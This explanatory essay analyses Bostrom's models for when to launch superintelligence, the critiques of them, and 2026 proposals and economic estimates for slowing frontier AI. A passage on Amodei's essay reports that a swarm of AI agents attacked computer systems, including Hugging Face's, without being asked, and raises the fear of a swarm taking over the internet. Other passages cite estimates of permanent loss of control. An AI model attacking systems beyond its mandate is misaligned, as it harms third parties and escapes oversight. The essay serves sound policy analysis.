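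The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so 1 percent a year is reasonable for about the next ten years. At that rate, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 8 percent instead of 19. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, that means waiting about eight and a half years instead of eight months.

### Discounting and a better life

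Bostrom next adds pure time preference, which moves the best launch date later because it reduces the value of distant centuries more than that of the next few years. A 3 percent rate also lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on people valuing the distant years of their lives as much as the next few.

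If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have another reason to hurry, since each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But at a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent yearly safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, because launching sooner would give up too large a chance of ever having it.

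If life will be better after the wait, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the initial risk is 50 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. With an initial risk of 80 percent and progress of only 1 percent a year, a higher discount rate still lengthens the wait, from 21.9 to 31.4 years.

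### When each extra year is worth less

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving extra years of life diminishing marginal utility, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from studies of how people value different lengths of life. The table shows how this and the earlier additions change the best wait when safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

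| Assumptions | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same, with life twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Same, with life ten times as good | none | 4.1 years |
| 3 percent, life twice as good, diminishing utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The assumed curvature is low. With a curvature of 0.26, someone with 40 years left would accept a gamble with equal chances of dying immediately and living about 102 more years. Many people would probably refuse it. The studies behind the figure concern ordinary lifespans, so they offer little evidence about how much people would value a ninth century of life. A higher curvature would justify longer waits.

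Correcting the death rate matters less once the model includes discounting and a better life, because much of the loss from waiting then comes from discounting. In the third row of the table, when the initial risk is 20 percent, using a 1 percent death rate lengthens the wait from zero to about a year and a half.

### A pause after the system exists

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system they intend to launch. Bostrom therefore separates the period before such a system exists from a possible pause afterward. In one scenario, the system is available today, and its risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on.

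In this scenario, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. The best pause is zero if the initial risk is 1 percent, 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. These pauses all end exactly when a period of faster research ends, so they mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom assumed.

If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, they should often build it fast and then pause before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and safety research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until the system is built. The best plan in the model is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which gives a risk of about 10.5 percent at launch. If people can't speed up development, the best plan is to pause for about nine months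 after the five years, which gives a risk of 9.4 percent. Hurrying adds about one percentage point of risk but brings the launch forward by four and a half years.

The strategy fails if developers build the system quickly and then don't pause. Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, but notes that the leader is ahead by only a few months. Without an agreement among competitors, a developer would probably lose its lead before the 1.3 years were over. The model also assumes that building the system faster creates no extra danger.

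### Changing death rates and safety tests

If medicine improved without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait longer for it. Suppose the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system became available. In the scenario where the system exists today, with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it would be 14.9 years. The prospect of such progress could be enough to justify a longer wait. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them about as much as waiting ten does now.

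Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise, because new drugs need long trials while AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make weapons or start wars. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months when the initial risk is 20 percent. One commenter objected that Bostrom shows what would happen if medicine advanced without superintelligence but never estimates how likely that is. The objection is fair, since even partial success against ageing over the next few decades would weaken the case for haste.

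In the last model, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They give equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and run a test each time safety research lowers the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk, for example, fails a test 30 percent of the time. People launch early after a series of passes and keep working after failures. In the scenario where the system exists today, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

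Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in that scenario from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety research in the later years is twice as fast, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases people are better off on average, as long as those in charge act on the results.

### The old, the sick and the poor

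The best wait differs from person to person. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The basic formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left, and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The formula understates the difference, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate as low as the one Bostrom expects AI to bring about, and so loses almost no expected life by waiting until that rate begins to rise with age.

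Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst-off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick may die before a safer launch is possible, and people with hard lives would lose less if the launch went badly and gain more if it went well. Bostrom also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

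This argument assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. One commenter considered a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received them. The average gain across humanity would then be about four hours of life, and any noticeable risk of extinction would outweigh it.

Bostrom also considers an objection he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The old would then have little to gain from AI, while the young could lose the decades they have left before 70. Prioritizing the worst-off would therefore mean prioritizing the young, which would make the best launch date considerably later.

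Bostrom replies that long lives seem unattractive today because old age brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but nobody asked the patients about living for centuries. Bostrom's reply also does not refute a milder version of the full-cup view, on which the years after 70 have less value but still some. That version would also favour a later date.

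### If AI doesn't cure ageing

The calculations so far assume a cure for ageing. Bostrom tests this assumption only when comparing developing superintelligence now with never developing it. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent instead of 97 percent. It would be 67 percent if life also became twice as good, and 93 percent if it became ten times as good.

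The table shows how much the best date depends on the cure, using other lifespans in the timing formula. It again assumes 10 percent yearly safety progress, no discounting and no improvement in quality of life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33 percent | 6 percent | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
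| 100 | 60 percent | 12 percent | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 | 80 percent | 15 percent | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 | 97 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A billion | nearly 100 percent | 19 percent | 5 months | 9.1 years |

If people could expect to live 60 years after AI arrives, the best delay is almost 11 years when the initial risk is 20 percent, or about four years if AI also makes life twice as good. A modest medical benefit therefore justifies a much longer delay than a cure for ageing does.

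Above a few hundred years, the exact lifespan hardly matters. A commenter objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point, but said his fuller models would not produce that result. The last row shows that the basic model doesn't produce it either.

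### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom counts only effects on people alive today. He leaves future generations, which his 2003 paper counted, to later work that he says might never get done. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the interests of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause could do harm by moving research to less careful countries, pushing it into the military, or lasting forever. He lists 14 such dangers but does not estimate how likely most of them are. He also acknowledges that a pause might increase funding for safety research.

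Critics doubt that these limits will stop people from using the paper to argue for speed. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paragraph restricting the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause" and says that Bostrom must take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the nautical slogan as general support for acceleration. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the paper's abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but it opens with the surgery comparison, stated as a fact about superintelligence rather than a consequence of that view.

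In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall position. He regards it as one part of a more complex ethics and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. This approach is reasonable, but readers can't use his tables to find the best launch date without first deciding how much weight the other parts deserve.

### Children and the survival of humanity

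Another criticism is that, even if only existing people count, the paper misdescribes what they want. Kulveit points out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Häggström likewise argues that Bostrom considers people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that an average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

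In the paper, Bostrom expects the effects of family ties to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. This works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover people who hope for grandchildren not yet born and have no such reason to hurry on those grandchildren's behalf. Bostrom replied that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

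Oliver Habryka, who took part in the earlier LessWrong debate about trading risk for time, was harsher. He compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, so the person-affecting view is closer to their actual behaviour than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than the present, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out as long as everyone now alive has a good life.

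Habryka's distinction changes the numbers substantially. The reader who found the error in the published table also calculated how long people should wait if they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. People could still expect about 1,008 more years of life, compared with 1,120 if they chose the wait that maximized their own life expectancy. In every case in Bostrom's basic table, the launch came at least four years later.

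### A deal that helps a few survivors

The same reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the first model would approve of a launch that was certain to kill almost 97 percent of people, as long as the survivors gained 1,400 years each. Most people would find this horrifying, but it is better in one respect than the model's original gamble, because the survivors could have children and rebuild, while nobody would survive if that gamble failed.

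Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises and omits other things that matter, including how the gains are distributed. He also thought that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that a deal in which deaths are certain leaves people with very unequal lives.

The reader responded that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is when the risk reaches 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance doesn't fully answer this objection, since a developer who launches at a 32 percent risk takes an action that may kill everyone.

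In Bostrom's model, people who recalculate each year will not always find that they should wait another three years. The risk falls each year, so the recommended wait gets shorter, and they launch when the risk reaches the threshold. However, Bostrom does mention the danger that if healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch.

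### The case that pausing harms billions

Some readers thought the paper didn't go far enough. One commenter argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that the LessWrong community avoids acknowledging this because the victims would include its members' own parents. The commenter thought speculation about people millions of years from now was a poor reason to give almost no weight to people alive today.

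A commenter who shared this outlook cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues as evidence that most people care little about the distant future. When the researchers asked in the simplest way, most participants did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad, but many more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The survey therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to the future once they think about it.

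Delay harms living people if AI would soon cure ageing and most disease. But a failed launch would deprive everyone of those cures and of the years they already expect to live. Even on a strictly person-affecting view, a pause that lowered the risk of failure by more than about three quarters of a percentage point a year would help the people the commenter wanted to protect by objecting to it.

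## What the 2026 proposals to slow AI would cost

A pause makes a launch safer only if people learn something useful during it. Economists who have studied this problem for new technologies in general find that the benefits of waiting can far outweigh the losses, depending on how people find out about the dangers.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings 100 units of benefit. If it is dangerous, adopting it does 300 units of irreversible damage. Adopting it today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units on average. Waiting a year loses 5 units of benefit. But if people find out during that year whether the technology is dangerous, they will adopt it only if it is safe, and the average rises to 0.8 × 95, or 76.

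Waiting is the better choice because the damage is irreversible. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after only 10 units of damage, adopting it today would be worth 78.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman develop this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive, but nobody knows whether it will lead to a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. A disaster would harm the industries that have adopted the technology, and some of them couldn't switch back. The best policy is to adopt gradually and speed up as confidence grows. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

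Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that people discover some harms only by using the technology. In the example above, waiting a year without learning anything lowers the average from 20 units to 16. Using the technology in a tenth of the economy for a year is worth about 70, because people learn of the danger while suffering only a tenth of the damage. Gans finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

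Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know how a developer learns. According to Gan, they show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the pace of development that changes with the evidence.

Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so using AI teaches people about existential risk only if weak systems fail in ways that show how stronger ones would fail. If they do, Gans's argument supports using current models widely, but not hurrying to build the next ones.

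### Amodei's waiting periods

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that current models fail in ways developers can learn from. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently, leaving developers little to study. This year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

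He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. He also proposes that democratic countries jointly limit the pace of progress and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

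*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. The most specific is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. A government agency could extend this period.

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips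 for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth, and because he thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential instead of arguing for it.

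### The AI Futures Project's longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, wants governments to go further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options, with example numbers:

- a temporary pause in improving the strongest models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes;
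- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research;
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

In August they considered the risk limit ideal if governments could carry it out well, but warned that it relies on subjective judgments. By December the group preferred to limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

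Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to reach a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

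Lifland also estimates the delay Anthropic's measures would cause. A six-week pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

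The table applies two of the earlier measures to these delays. The first is lost American output, based on the example in which AI adds one percentage point to growth for ten years and a one-year delay loses 3 trillion dollars. The second is how far a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would have to fall to make up for the deaths during the delay, if AI would have saved everyone who dies.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Output lost | Break-even fall in a 10 percent risk |
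|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | about 20 billion dollars | 0.005 percentage points |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | about 4 weeks | about 230 billion dollars | 0.05 percentage points |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.9 to 1.25 trillion dollars | 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | about a year | 3 trillion dollars | 0.7 percentage points |

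Whether a much longer slowdown would save more lives than it loses depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. About 7 percent of people die in ten years at the current rate. For someone who counts only living people and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, a ten-year delay would have to lower that risk by 7 percentage points to be worthwhile. At 75 percent, it would have to lower the risk by only about 2 points, because the people who die waiting would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway. The AI Futures Project uses 75 percent in its worked example, so its willingness to wait many years is consistent with its view of the danger.

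### What a year of safety research could buy

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has made the most detailed estimate of what a slowdown would cost AI's customers. In the main model, Gan follows one AI laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The government won't allow a delay of more than 12 months to any milestone, because a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped. It also wants to cap the risk at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

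Gan also needs an estimate of how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project judges that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates the monthly effect from it. With the chance of survival again written as e^(−H), the cumulative hazard H is 1.386 at a 75 percent risk and 0.511 at a 40 percent risk. The pause itself adds about 0.018. For the total to fall to 0.511, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of the remaining later danger, which leaves 36 percent of it after a year. Gan calls this monthly rate the fitted productivity of safety research.

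Without safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. If the laboratory uses all its chips for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as fitted, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

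### Starting late on the original schedule

Gan's solution is for the laboratory to learn first and then follow the same development path it would have taken at full speed. This works because its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory uses half its chips for capability research. A year later it has four times as many chips, so an eighth of them can do the same research. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, with seven eighths of its chips free for safety research or customers.

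| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it meets the cap (fitted = 1) | Customer services lost over two years | Over five years | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare chips for safety | 0.69 | all | 13 percent | 8 percent at 0.69, 2 percent at 1 |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40 percent of chips for safety | 1 | about half | 4.1 percent | 8 percent at 1 |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 51 percent | 4.7 percent | 9 percent at 1, above the monthly cap |

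The loss is only 13 percent, even though customers get nothing for 30 months under the plan, because Gan expects AI services to become so much more valuable that the first two years make up only about a fourteenth of the five-year total. If services were worth the same every month, losing 30 months out of 60 would mean losing half the total value.

Gan reports lost services and risk separately and doesn't reduce the services by the chance that nobody survives to use them. With that reduction, people can expect to enjoy only about a quarter of the promised five-year services at full speed, where the risk is 75 percent. They can expect about 80 percent under the 13 percent plan, so slowing down gives them more.

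### If the judgments are wrong

The 75 percent figure is one group's judgment. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that the median in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk doesn't change how productive safety research must be, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion, but it does affect whether the plan is worthwhile. Counting only the first five years of services, I calculate that the 13 percent plan breaks even if the risk at full speed is about 14 percent, and the 4.1 percent plan breaks even if that risk is between 4 and 5 percent.

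 The catastrophe's effects would last much longer than five years, so on a longer view both plans are worthwhile at lower risks.

The productivity of safety research matters even more. If it is half the fitted value, Gan's method of enforcing the cap, which slows the laboratory whenever it reaches the limit, delays some milestones by 25 months. At a quarter, the delay is 52 months. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8.

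Gan also tests Bostrom's suggestion that a pause should come late, when researchers have stronger models to study. In the basic scenario, an immediate 12-month pause that moves research chips to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. When development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a government that aims for a late pause can easily miss the right moment.

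### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A laboratory can also do more safety research without delaying better models, by using chips that would otherwise serve its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the chips from capability research. Customers lose in both cases. In the first, they get less service now. In the second, they wait longer for better models and for the day when the laboratory finishes its capability research and can use those chips to serve them.

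Chips for safety work can come from customers or from capability research. The better source for customers depends on how many of the chips freed when the research finishes they can use. If they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all computing power, finishing early is valuable enough to them that the chips should come from their share. Below that threshold, they lose less if the chips come from capability research. The threshold changes with the laboratory's starting point. According to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that with this split, customers lose less if the chips come from capability research, even if they could later use every chip the research frees.

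If customers give up about two months' worth of their normal services over the 18 months, mostly near the beginning, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, so nobody waits longer for a cure that depends on stronger AI. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on the same judgments about safety research, but they suggest that governments should consider moving chips away from customers before delaying new capabilities.

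### The lead over rivals

Neither of Gan's papers assigns a value to America's lead over China. Under the 12-month deadline, shrinking the lead counts as harmless for the first 12 months, and any longer delay is ruled out. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has argued that stricter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A year-long slowdown would use up much or all of that lead.

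Losing the lead to a less careful developer also raises the risk. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with a careful developer who has about an 80 percent chance of a good outcome and rivals who have 60 percent. If a delay would raise the careful developer's chance to 85 percent, it would still do more harm than good if it had more than a 20 percent chance of letting a rival finish first, because a 20 percent chance of losing 25 points cancels the 5-point gain.

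In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States' few months' lead matters less than its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them.

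Parrack adds that the American lead is worth little while China can steal or copy American models, and that a slower pace would give laboratories time to protect them. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. Parrack also points out that rushing causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

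These replies are fairly convincing for a slowdown of a year or so, provided export controls hold. They are weaker for the many years Lifland wants, because China could build more of its own chips in that time. But Lifland wants most of the slowdown to happen under an agreement that also binds China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also notes that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one. Neither country would lose its lead in a mutual pause, but each would have to check that the other was complying.

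### Idle chips and lost investment

A pause could also waste expensive equipment. Suppose a company has chips worth 100 billion dollars that become obsolete in five years, losing 20 billion dollars of value a year. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research uses 64 percent of a company's computing power. If the chips used for that research stood idle for a year, the company would waste nearly 13 billion dollars.

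Larsen and Dean avoid most of this waste by using the chips for other work. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing power, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the idle share stays at 7 percent. If the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, as Gan assumes, customers would get about 64 percent more value from the models they already have. This would make up for part of what they lose by waiting for better ones.

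The company might still lose money, since it would probably have to cut prices to sell more than two and a half times as much service. Some chips may also be hard to reassign. In the financial filing Gan cites, Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can direct to any use, but warns that some leased or dedicated equipment could prove poorly suited to its needs.

Investors might respond to a slowdown by building fewer data centres, whereas Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any policy. Slower growth alone would not make the plan to learn first and catch up later fail. In a version where all the danger comes from models in use, the plan requires safety research to be 3 percent more productive than the theoretical minimum, or 17 percent more productive if computing power did not grow. But customers would lose a larger share of their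 services under slower growth, because the later years would no longer be worth so much more than the early ones.

Calls to slow AI have not deterred investors so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record, two months after Amodei's first essay. But investors knew then that Amodei opposed a halt, so the offering is weak evidence of how they would react to a long, mandatory one.

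### Delayed cures

Gan measures what paying customers lose, which leaves out most of a cure's value to the patients it would save. If AI would have saved everyone who dies during a year's delay, safety research must reduce existential risk enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk is 75 percent, the research must remove about 0.3 percent of that risk. It must remove about 7 percent if the risk is 10 percent, about 14 percent if it is 5 percent, and about 74 percent if it is 1 percent.

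A year of safety research at Gan's fitted productivity removes 64 percent of the risk, so the delay would be worth even this loss unless the initial risk were close to 1 percent. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent could believe safety research is several times less effective than Gan does and still favour the year's delay for the sake of people now alive.

Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during most of the proposed slowdowns, and Larsen and Dean's plan would give them more computing power. But Gan's strictest plan would give customers, including hospitals and drug developers, no computing power for 30 months. A government that adopted it would need to make exceptions for them, which would leave fewer chips for safety research.

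### A pause that doesn't end

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but thinks adjusting the speed of progress is different. Governments could speed up AI progress when security is good and slow it when institutions can't keep up. Leicht warns that nobody has yet settled what this would mean in practice, and that policymakers may rush into a flawed version.

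If a pause became permanent, people would lose all the benefits of more advanced AI. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, and a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, as Bostrom assumes. Counting deaths during the year, the pause helps people alive today if the chance that it becomes permanent is less than about 5 percent. A planner who counted future generations could accept a much larger chance, because in Ord's million-year example a permanent ban would remove only a tiny share of the future's value. But if people need advanced AI to protect them from other existential risks, a permanent ban could be nearly as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

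The proposals differ in how they would end. Amodei's waiting period expires after a fixed number of days for each model, although an agency could extend it. Lifland and colleagues describe their complete pause as a stopgap until rules exist that allow training to resume. But Lifland's larger aim is to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and nobody can say when that will be. An agreement that expired unless governments renewed it would be less likely to become a permanent ban by accident, but it might end too soon.

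A pause can also end too abruptly if laboratories keep buying chips during it and then use them all at once, because AI may then advance faster than it would have without the pause. In Gan's scenario this faster progress does no harm. Even a 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if it comes at the start, because the laboratory afterwards spends less time with each dangerous model. But Gan assumes that rushing doesn't make each advance riskier. If it does, the laboratory would be safer resuming at the original pace, using only as many of its new chips for capability research as that pace requires.

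## Whether gains to the living can justify a risk to everyone

The developer in the earlier example can launch advanced AI today with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, or in a year with a 9 percent chance. About 60 million people will die during that year. Launching today might save some of them, or as many later patients if AI's cures take time to arrive. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point by waiting would reduce expected deaths by about 80 million.

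Waiting saves 80 million lives, so it leads to fewer deaths even if AI could have prevented all 60 million deaths during the delay and future people are not counted. If AI could have prevented only half of those deaths, the number of lives lost by waiting falls to 30 million.

### Counting years of life

A count of deaths doesn't show how many years each person loses, so the table gives life-years, in billions, for people alive today. The figures are based on an average of 40 remaining years of life without AI. They slightly overstate the loss from waiting because they leave out the chance that the launch fails.

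| What a successful AI would do | Lost by waiting a year | Gained from the lower risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone half of all deaths by 20 years | 0.6 | 4 | Wait |
| Postpone every death by 20 years | 1.2 | 4.8 | Wait |
| Give everyone 1,400 more years | 84 | 112 | Wait |
| Make life three times as good but no longer | 16 | 9.6 | Launch |
| Give everyone 1,400 more years, three times as good | 268 | 336 | Wait |

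Longer lives don't change the conclusion, because everyone else would lose equally long lives in an extinction. Counting 1,400 years for each patient but only 40 for each extinction victim makes haste wrongly appear better. The 40-year figure is right only if the alternative is never to launch AI.

In the fourth row, launching today is better than waiting because the delay harms everyone, not only the people who die during it. Each of 8 billion people spends a year at today's quality of life instead of a year worth three times as much. The case for speed can therefore be stronger if AI relieves poverty and illness soon than if it gives people very long lives.

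The weight given to future people matters more if waiting reduces the risk less. Suppose waiting lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million expected lives among people now alive. If AI could have saved all 60 million people who die during the wait, launching today is better for people now alive by 52 million lives. But about 130 million babies are born each year, so another thousand years of humanity at that rate would add 130 billion people. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points then saves 130 million expected future lives, and waiting is better if a future life counts for at least 40 percent as much as a present one. If humanity would last a million years, a future life would need to count for only 1/2,500 as much. A background risk that stays high would shorten that future, so each future life would have to count for more.

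### The impersonal case and tiny probabilities

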